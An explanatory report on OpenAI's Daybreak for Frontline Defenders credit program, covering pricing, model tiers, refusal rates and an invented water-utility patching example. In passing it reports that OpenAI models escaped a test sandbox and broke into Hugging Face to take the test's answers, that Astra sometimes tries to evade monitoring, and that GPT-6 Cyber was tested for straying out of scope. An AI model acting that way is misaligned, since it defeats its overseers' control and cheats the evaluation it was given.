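# How OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders program works

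## Why OpenAI made the pledge and what it announced

Daybreak for Frontline Defenders gives organizations with small security budgets subsidized use of OpenAI's models so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. OpenAI announced the $1 billion commitment on 3 September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) and wants recipients to use it within six months. The company uses "frontline defenders" to mean people who secure essential services with little money or staff, such as a technician at a water district or the IT office of a rural county. The program extends Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber-defense program, which gives verified organizations access to its models and tools for authorized security work.

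### Flaws, fixes and the people who have to make them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker could use. Some lie deep in code. In 2026 OpenAI's researchers had one of their models study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recounts that V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers. The result could be a far larger number than the program expected, which an attacker could use to read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. Others are mundane. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked a model to examine his personal website, and within about 15 minutes it listed 13 issues, including mail settings that let strangers forge email from him. Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that many of the 13 probably could not be exploited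 on their own.

Suspected vulnerabilities therefore need validation, which means checking that they are real and that someone could exploit them. Without it, a long list of findings is mostly a burden. Maintainers of open-source software already have to sift through thousands of reports, many of them false alarms, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The next step is a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Someone has to write it, test that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. An attacker can still get in until the patch is installed.

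At a water plant, some of those machines are operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Restarting an office laptop to install a patch takes a few minutes, but restarting a pump controller may interrupt the water supply. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a jointly signed open letter that OpenAI published in August 2026, advises using "compensating controls" (other barriers around the unpatched machine) where a patch would disrupt an essential service.

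Small utilities and towns have very few people to do this work. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses, and that many also need workers who understand the physical systems they are protecting. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) notes that attackers also work outside office hours, and not every organization has a security team on duty when news of a flaw breaks on a Friday night.

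AI models can take over part of the labor, at a price that depends on the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A model uses a great many tokens when it goes through a utility's old code, tests suspected flaws and drafts repairs. Credits are prepaid or waived use of OpenAI's own products, counted in dollars but not paid out as cash. They can cover the model's search through the code but not the wages of the technician who installs the fix.

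### From Trusted Access for Cyber to the open letter

The pledge grew out of a problem with OpenAI's own safeguards. A request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to exploit them, and a model that refuses both leaves the programmer without help. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale. The same day, OpenAI announced a pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), in which security workers who established their identity and purpose would get fewer refusals. OpenAI added $10 million in credits, a hundredth of what it would pledge in September.

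Trusted Access grew quickly, at first among wealthy organizations. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program was opening to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later the company named participants including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and NVIDIA. The first credits went to four security firms, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, on the theory that specialists could fix widely used software.

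Daybreak followed on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*, or 12 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. Trusted Access had mainly given vetted people access to models. Daybreak combined those models with tools that map how an attacker might get into a program, test suspected flaws in isolation and propose patches. Practitioners who spoke to Infosecurity Magazine liked the direction but doubted that anyone could keep up with the output. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium said that faster discovery "tightens the bottleneck around remediation", since many organizations still struggle with monthly patching and may soon face dozens or hundreds of small patches a week. By 22 June OpenAI was saying much the same, that patching had replaced finding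 flaws as the slow part.

Then, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability that month and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to take the test's answers. Two members of Congress cited the breach in a bill introduced two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 26 August, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026).

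On 10 August the company divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red is a restricted tier with specialized cyber models for more sensitive work. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In his mid-August essay, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. He also set out ten steps for other organizations, beginning with commitment from their leaders and an AI agent for the security team.

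OpenAI led an open letter published on 27 August, which its rivals Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted more than 100 other signatories besides OpenAI and Anthropic that day. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* put the total at nearly 130, and by 3 September OpenAI was citing more than 150 organizations. The letter called on every organization's leaders to treat cyber defense as an immediate priority, and on governments to fund it where essential services lack the staff or money. It asked AI companies to provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI also made its own commitments, including subsidized Daybreak access for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators. A week later, OpenAI put the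 value of that promise at $1 billion.

### The defender's window

OpenAI wants defenders to use AI to fix security flaws before attackers can use similar AI to exploit them. Existing software and networks are full of old bugs, forgotten permissions and careless settings that nobody had the time or skill to find. AI makes them easy for both defenders and attackers to find. For now, OpenAI releases its strongest cyber capabilities only to people it has vetted, which gives defenders a head start. The head start will not last, because other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without supervision. Brockman said these models are "only a few months behind the frontier". OpenAI therefore wants to begin with the organizations that have the most to repair and the fewest resources to do it.

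Brockman described the Hugging Face break-in as a preview of what an ordinary attacker will soon be able to do. He is more hopeful about the longer term. OpenAI is training models to write far more secure code than people do, and he expects models good at mathematics to prove that a program is free of certain flaws, which could permanently shift the economics of security in defenders' favor.

OpenAI sells the tools that the argument recommends, so its premise about attackers needs independent support, and there is a fair amount. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company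 Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. During most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. However, no one was defending the simulated networks, and AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

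Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, largely answered that. It came out in August, and Brockman's essay linked to it as the model likely to speed up the threat, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model can build complete, working attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which also restricts its strongest cyber models and has a stake in the argument. The research group Epoch AI has less of a stake, and its report *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

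Software makers often publish the code of a fix before the updated program reaches users, and a skilled reader can work backward from the fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes another Epoch AI experiment, in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model produced web pages that could steal files from anyone who opened them. For flaws of this kind, there is no longer a safe interval between the publication of a fix and its installation. An organization that installs updates late is now more exposed than it was a year ago, even if every vendor patches promptly.

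So attackers get comparable models about half a year later. If the gap Epoch AI measured were to hold, open-weight models would match the closed models of early September 2026 in March or April 2027, as OpenAI's six months for using the credits run out. That is an extrapolation from a few models, and the gap has changed before.

It is less certain how much attackers will use such models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw little sign in mid-September that attackers were routinely using AI to discover new flaws. He guessed that they didn't need to, because they could still get in through flaws that had been public for years. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong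 about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", he was nervous about that view but largely kept to it. He reasoned that the trouble had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products, and that an attacker who finds a flaw must still take several more steps to do harm.

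Sanabria's point may matter most for a small town. If attackers rely on old, known vulnerabilities, the town gains more from fixing those than from searching for new ones, and much of that work does not need the most powerful model. The open letter's signatories similarly recommended cheaper models for broad coverage and the strongest ones for the hardest problems. The work is still urgent because AI also makes old vulnerabilities quicker to exploit, but the urgency depends more on the state of small organizations' systems than on when the next open-weight model appears.

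### The announcement of 3 September

Brockman presented the program to 300 security leaders at a summit at OpenAI's headquarters, Axios reported. The same day, the company released Astra, which it said can sometimes try to evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is worldwide and covers subsidized access to Daybreak models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI said it would start in the United States and intended to expand to partner countries "in the coming weeks".

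Daybreak for America gathers all of OpenAI's US work on essential services under one name. It gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC, which helps state, local, tribal and territorial governments with cyber defense. OpenAI also said it had already offered help after attacks on US water systems that summer.

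The Daybreak Defense Network consists of security companies that build Daybreak models into their own products and services. The companies announced more than 35 of these that day. OpenAI described the network as a way to reach "enterprise defenders", which makes it a slightly odd fit for a program for organizations without money. A town would benefit only if it gets a product or service from one of those companies.

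OpenAI also said that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. All of them had joined before OpenAI offered the $1 billion. The company named cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement among them, but gave no separate count of water utilities or local governments. Because the 2,000 figure includes workspaces, the number of organizations may be lower.

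## What the $1 billion in credits pays for

The $1 billion is credit rather than cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* called it "credit against OpenAI's own products", so a water district could not use its share to replace an old pump controller. In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Unlike the credits, grants can pay for people and equipment.

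It is unclear whether the $1 billion covers training and technical support as well as access to Daybreak. At the top of its announcement, OpenAI commits $1 billion in "subsidized Daybreak access, training, technical support, and partnerships". Further down, the full $1 billion is "in subsidized Daybreak access", and OpenAI wants it used within six months. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) counts training and support as part of the billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* describes $1 billion for subsidizing access, and *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes $1 billion in AI credits. OpenAI's announcement never calls the billion "credits", although the company's sign-up form is titled *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

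Whether the $1 billion includes hands-on help or only model use could matter a good deal to a town with no security staff. If OpenAI put a tenth of the money into hands-on help, valued at $250 an hour, it would owe 400,000 hours. If the whole billion is for model use, it owes none, and it can decide how much training, if any, to provide in addition.

### How credits turn into tokens

OpenAI charges for its models by the million tokens, at three different rates. Input tokens are the text that the model reads. Cached input is text that the model has recently read and that OpenAI has kept in a reusable form, for which it charges a tenth of the input price or less. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost the most. The rate card that OpenAI gives its large business customers adds up the bill like this:

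cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a utility uses a model to review 500,000 lines of old code. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is 5 million tokens of input. The model then goes back over the code ten times, which adds 50 million cached tokens, and writes 5 million tokens of reasoning, tests and draft patches. GPT-6 Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, costs $20 per million tokens for input, $2 for cached input and $100 for output. The review would cost $100 for input, $100 for cached input and $500 for output, or $700 in total. With GPT-6 Sol, a mainline model at a tenth of those rates, it would cost $70. These quantities are guesses, and a real review could easily use several times more or less.

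Some settings change the bill. Asking a model to reason harder doesn't change the price per token, but it usually makes the model write more tokens. Fast mode, where OpenAI offers it, doubles the rates. Use in an environment that meets FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, costs 10% more. Under the November price list for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, eligible background requests on some mainline models cost 30% less if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% less for up to eight. Checks of old code can usually wait overnight.

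Recipients' credits may also start to run out faster or slower even if they change nothing. In September OpenAI offered one model name for each Daybreak tier that always points to the tier's newest model, "with pricing adjusted to match". At the time, the Red name pointed to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which cost $12.50 for input and $75 for output. A switch to GPT-6 Cyber would raise the input price by 60% and the output price by 33%. For Daybreak Blue, a switch from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol would halve both of that tier's prices.

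### What $1 million and $1 billion buy

The table below assumes that the full $1 billion is spent on model use at OpenAI's late-November list prices, with four input tokens for each output token and no caching or discounts.

| Model and tier | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Tokens for $1 million | Tokens for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (Blue) | $0.10 / $0.50 | 5.6 trillion | 5,600 trillion |
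| GPT-6 Sol (Blue) | $2 / $10 | 278 billion | 278 trillion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Blue) | $4 / $20 | 139 billion | 139 trillion |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber (Red) | $12.50 / $75 | 40 billion | 40 trillion |
| GPT-6 Cyber (Red) | $20 / $100 | 28 billion | 28 trillion |

The GPT-5.6 Sol price was a promotion due to end on 30 November, according to OpenAI's API price list, so it may have gone up since. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol became available in Daybreak Blue on Amazon's cloud on 1 December. Amazon's prices may differ from OpenAI's.

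The $1 billion in credits buys 200 times as many tokens of the cheapest model as of the most expensive. Caching has a smaller but still large effect on the total. If three quarters of the input came from the cache, the average price of a million GPT-6 Cyber tokens would fall from $36 to about $25, and $1 billion would buy around 40 trillion tokens instead of 28 trillion.

$1 million pays for about 1,400 of the hypothetical code reviews with GPT-6 Cyber or 14,000 with GPT-6 Sol, and $1 billion pays for 1.4 million or 14 million. Small utilities and towns have far too little code of their own to need that many reviews, so code review alone is unlikely to use up the credits.

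### What the pledge costs OpenAI

The $1 billion is presumably measured at the list price an ordinary customer would pay. An obvious objection is that the pledge costs OpenAI far less than that. OpenAI has not published its own cost of answering a request, which is mostly chips, electricity and data centers.

Recent price cuts show that OpenAI's prices are a poor guide to its costs. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, three weeks after releasing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the company credited more efficient serving, but cheaper Chinese open-weight models were also putting pressure on its prices. The new input price was 20 cents per million tokens, which implies about $1 before the cut. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reports that the company again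 attributed the lower prices to better serving and caching. The input price of OpenAI's cheapest model therefore fell by about 90% in under three months. An outsider cannot tell how much of that drop came from lower costs and how much from OpenAI accepting less profit.

OpenAI sells Daybreak Blue at half price to governments it has verified. Unless it loses money on those sales, serving Blue costs it no more than half the list price. If the same is true of the whole pledge, the direct cost would be $500 million or less. If serving costs 20% of list price, it would be $200 million. Both figures are illustrations and leave out staff time.

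The credits could cost OpenAI closer to their face value in two situations. If OpenAI is short of computing capacity, credit users take up chips that could have served paying customers. If a recipient would have bought the same service anyway, OpenAI loses the whole sale. A regional bank is more likely to have bought the service than a rural water district.

A town has little reason to care what the credits cost OpenAI. If it would otherwise have paid $20,000 for the same work, it saves $20,000, whatever OpenAI's margin is. But most of the intended recipients would not have paid, which is why the program exists. To them the credits are worth less than face value, and possibly nothing if nobody has time to install the fixes. OpenAI's margin is therefore a good reason to distrust $1 billion as a measure of its generosity, but it gives a utility little reason to turn the credits down.

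"Subsidized" could also mean discounted rather than free. OpenAI has not published the discount rate, but at 50% off, recipients would pay $500 million for $1 billion of use at list price. If the $1 billion counts only the discount, they would have to use $2 billion worth at list price and pay half of it themselves, even though OpenAI chose them for their small budgets. When OpenAI announced half-price terms for governments, it described them as building on the $1 billion commitment, so some of the $1 billion may be discounts on sales.

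### Six months to use it

The six-month period that starts on 3 September 2026 ends in early March 2027. To meet the target, recipients would have to use about $167 million in credits a month, or $5.5 million a day.

OpenAI has not said how many recipients it expects, so any average depends on a guess. When OpenAI made the pledge, 2,000 organizations and workspaces already had Daybreak. If the same number took part in this program, each would get an average of $500,000, or about $83,000 a month. This is only a rough comparison, because the 2,000 include security companies that may not qualify for help. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, which supply the same people all year. If all of them took part and nobody else did, each would get an average of $20,000, or about $3,300 a month.

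Even the smaller sum would pay for 28 of the imagined reviews with GPT-6 Cyber, or about 285 with GPT-6 Sol. A system serving a few hundred households probably runs software that other companies wrote, and would mainly want help with settings, passwords and remote connections, which takes few tokens. OpenAI will more easily reach its target if much of the billion goes to large grid operators, state governments and open-source projects, which have far more code to check. Falling prices also make the target harder to reach, because the same work uses less credit.

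At an even pace, recipients would have used about $520 million in credits by 6 December. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figure for credits awarded or used, so it is unclear whether the program is on schedule. A slow start would be unsurprising, since the company has to vet recipients and many of them have to learn the tools.

The most specific terms so far are for a side offer to customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. OpenAI (2026) announced an expanded partnership with AWS on 1 December. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI will fund up to $25 million in credits for AWS customers in essential services. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000 to spend on Daybreak models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and the credits expire on 31 March 2027.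 The full $25 million would cover 500 customers.

It is unclear whether these credits count toward the $1 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* gives the same amounts without connecting them to the September pledge. If they do count, they make up 2.5% of it. Eligibility reportedly depends on a customer's industry, with no mention of a small budget, so a large power company might qualify while a village utility without an AWS account would not.

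OpenAI has published no such cap and no expiry date for the main program. Early March is a target for using the credits, and the company could extend it, let unused credits lapse or move them to other recipients. OpenAI also hasn't said how it will divide the billion between the United States and partner countries. A water utility therefore can't tell how much credit to plan for, or whether it will have to pay list price, pay a reduced rate or stop when its credits run out.

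### Earlier pledges

The September pledge is far larger than anything OpenAI had previously promised for security. In early 2026, OpenAI distributed $10 million in credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. Those credits went first to specialist security firms, and in April OpenAI was looking for more teams with "a proven track record". Such teams know how to use the credits, but many of the people OpenAI now wants to reach have never run a code-scanning tool, so a hundred times the credits may well produce less than a hundred times the fixes.

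By August, OpenAI said it had committed $17 million in API credits and direct support to open-source security. After the summer's water attacks, it offered up to $1 million to states and utilities.

Anthropic made the closest comparable pledge. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, a tenth of OpenAI's later figure, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Unlike credits, donations can cover maintainers' living expenses while they fix bugs. The two credit totals are hard to compare because each company counts credits at its own prices and neither total shows how much recipients will use.

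### Dependence on one supplier

Critics of the pledge also worry about what happens when the credits end. The AI news site AInauten saw an opportunity for utilities and hospitals, but warned that an organization whose defenses depend on a single vendor will be in a weak position to negotiate later. Staff learn one company's tools and write scripts around its models, so the tools are still part of their daily routine after the credits are gone. A water system that had been using $3,300 in credits a month would face a bill of about $40,000 a year to continue at list price.

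Mboizi argued that Daybreak leaves customers some freedom, since they can also reach it through products from security companies such as Cisco and Okta and through open-source testing tools. He was writing about large companies, however, and the freedom is only partial, because customers who use products that run on Daybreak models can change security companies but still depend on OpenAI.

Most repairs outlast the subscription. Once a utility has closed an exposed remote connection or installed a patch, it stays protected against that flaw even if it never pays OpenAI again. It could also switch to a rival model. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones, then by the time the credits run out a utility could download one roughly as capable as the closed models of September 2026. It would need hardware and someone to run the model, or a security company to run it instead.

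How much recipients come to depend on the program will vary with how they use it. A town that spends its credits on a backlog of old flaws can stop in March and keep the benefit, while one that relies on the models for daily monitoring would lose that monitoring. OpenAI encourages continuous use. Alongside the pledge, it published the design of its "Defense Factory", in which AI agents constantly look for flaws and prepare fixes for people to review. AInauten advised applicants to check the terms on duration, data access and exit before they build essential work around the program.

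## The Daybreak models and tools

Recipients can use credits only on models they have permission to use, and OpenAI grants that permission by tier. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams, and a small utility or town would normally start there. Daybreak Red requires separate approval.

### What Blue and Red allow

OpenAI limits the use of its models for security work in two ways. Software outside the model screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous, and OpenAI also trains the model to decline some requests. Both hinder legitimate security work. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models.

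When OpenAI introduced Blue that month, it removed the outside screening but did not change the model's training. OpenAI then measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a Red model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

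Blue therefore makes almost no difference to requests that resemble an attack. It is meant to stop the screening from interrupting ordinary defensive work, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that, so a utility can't tell how much it would gain over the public version. OpenAI has also begun to describe the tier more cautiously. In August it wrote that Blue "removes those guardrails", but by late November it wrote on its help page that users would get fewer refusals, with most safeguards still in force.

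On that page, OpenAI lists Blue's main uses as reviewing code, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, studying malicious software, writing rules that detect intrusions, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission, and red teaming, which simulates a wider attack. Red customers can also have a model write an exploit, a working attack on a vulnerability, to prove the vulnerability is real. Customers in both tiers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

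A water district on Blue could ask a model to explain a suspicious login, look for flaws in its billing software or check a fix. The model would probably refuse to attack the district's live website, because OpenAI gives penetration testing of systems in daily use as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol declines even without the screening. Some of this work doesn't require Daybreak, since OpenAI expects its mainline models to help any customer with secure code review and patching.

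The table shows which models each tier offered in late November. "Standard" means the refusals every customer gets, and "reduced" means fewer refusals for security work.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
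| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | With separate approval |

Blue customers have to choose between newer models that refuse more and older ones that refuse less. At the November launch, OpenAI said it was extending early access to Astra through Blue, but Blue customers get Astra with the standard refusals. OpenAI says it is working on reduced refusals for them.

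Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects, and anyone using the Codex app must also turn on a switch before making a request. A technician who misses the switch would get the public version's refusals and might conclude that the program doesn't work.

### GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and released it on 10 August. It outperformed Sol on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack in a controlled environment. It was also better at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity.

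Sol, the cheaper mainline model, did better on some other tests. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities in a codebase and reporting them well, which OpenAI attributed to Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best and used fewer tokens on a harder test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine when OpenAI limited each attempt to 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600 turns. Sol costs about a third as much per token and may well be the better choice for a town that needs a clear explanation to pass on to a contractor.

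The specialized model is more useful to people who study widely used software. OpenAI's researchers used it to find three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database and more than 400 vulnerabilities in an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to finish research that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner, and OpenAI published his comment in its announcement.

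GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI based on Astra, followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasizes two aims for the model: finding vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit in practice and staying within the limits a researcher sets. For the launch, OpenAI's researchers tested the model on the Linux kernel and Firefox, which specialists have been inspecting for years.

GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same research setup. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. They could give an attacker full control of a machine, but the attacker would first need access to an ordinary account on it.

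The model also found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws, so a water utility can benefit without using GPT-6 Cyber, just by keeping its browsers up to date. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

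OpenAI ran these tests itself, but its system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, also includes an assessment by an outside laboratory, Irregular, which saw less improvement over Astra. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

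OpenAI nevertheless rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its internal risk scale. As Axios explained in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this rating means a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber one level lower, at High.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also tested whether the new model would attack other people's systems. It gave the model a difficult task, put deliberately vulnerable services within its reach, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

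That result may matter more to a water utility than any of the exploit scores, because an agent that strays from a billing website to a pump controller could accidentally interrupt the water supply. But OpenAI both trained the model to stay in bounds and designed the test, and a utility's network may lead an agent out of bounds in ways the test did not cover. Keeping the agent on a separate copy of the system is still safer.

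Few frontline defenders will use GPT-6 Cyber soon. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of Red customers and promised to reach the rest within weeks, but in late November the model still required separate approval. By default, API requests to the model must come from approved networks. OpenAI plans to give operators of critical infrastructure their own group within Red, which could make the model easier for a large utility to obtain.

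### How Codex and Codex Security use the models

A model by itself reads and writes text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model open files, run programs and edit code. OpenAI describes Codex as the part of Daybreak that connects the models to code, tools, tests and human reviewers. Codex Security organizes the work of investigating a suspected flaw, checking it, and preparing a repair and a report. Customers can also reach Daybreak models through ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, but OpenAI recommends Codex over ChatGPT for this work.

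An agent that can run programs can also do damage, so OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use Codex in "auto-review" mode. In this mode, an automatic check examines any action that needs extra permissions and can block it before it runs. OpenAI also advises customers to keep agents away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to specify in advance which systems agents may use and what actions they may take.

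OpenAI divides the work into six steps: inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate and prove. The example below shows how a small water utility might take an old customer portal through these steps. The example and its figures are invented.

The utility serves 9,000 households, which use the portal to see and pay their bills. A contractor who has since retired wrote the portal in 2013. The utility employs one IT technician and pays a local web developer by the hour. It has approval for Daybreak Blue.

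Inventory means finding out what the organization has and what each part connects to. The technician gives Codex a copy of the portal's code without any customer data. Codex lists the portal's pages, the outside software it relies on, the databases it reads and the systems it exchanges files with. The list includes a test version of the site that nobody remembered to shut down, and the technician takes it offline that afternoon. For the rest of the job, the technician allows Codex to work on the copy but not on the live portal or anything on the network that runs the pumps.

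In the discover step, Codex Security uses GPT-6 Sol to read the portal's 60,000 lines of code and returns 22 suspected vulnerabilities. One is that the page that displays a bill checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the bill belongs to that visitor.

Next, the agent checks the suspicions. It runs the copied portal in an isolated environment with made-up customers and bills, and writes a test in which one customer requests another's bill. The portal shows the bill, which confirms the flaw. Blue is sufficient here because an ordinary software test can confirm the problem. If the technician could confirm a flaw only by writing an exploit, the utility would need a Red customer or an outside specialist. Of the 22 suspicions, six are real, nine are false alarms and seven concern code that the portal no longer uses.

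Somebody then has to assign the repairs and decide their order. The billing flaw exposes customers' names and addresses, so the technician puts it first and gives it to the web developer. Two other problems are in outdated server software that the hosting company has to replace. The remaining three are minor and can wait until next month. A model can suggest this order, but it can't commit the hosting company's time or approve the developer's invoice.

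To fix the billing flaw, Codex drafts a patch that adds the missing check in one place, where all three of the portal's billing pages will use it. It then runs the portal's tests. The draft keeps customers out of each other's accounts, but it also locks out the billing clerk, who needs to open any customer's bill. Codex corrects the patch and adds a test for the clerk's account. The developer reads every changed line, rewrites a confusing error message and approves the patch. On Tuesday morning the technician makes a backup and installs the patch.

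The last step is to prove that the repair works. Before installation, Codex repeats the original test on the patched copy, and the portal no longer shows the other customer's bill. After installation, the technician repeats the test on the live portal with two test accounts and confirms that customers can still pay. Codex Security's report records the flaw, the test results before and after the repair, and the person who approved the change. The utility keeps the tests and runs them again whenever the developer edits the portal.

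At the earlier estimate of $70 per 500,000 lines, the initial review would cost less than $10 in credits, and the later tests and drafts might double or triple that. Five hours of the developer's time at $100 an hour would cost $500, which the credits would not cover.

The example is also easier than many real cases, because this utility has its portal's source code. A utility that rents its portal from a software company usually can't read or change the code. It could use Daybreak to check its own settings and accounts, but it would have to report a suspected flaw to the supplier and wait for a fix.

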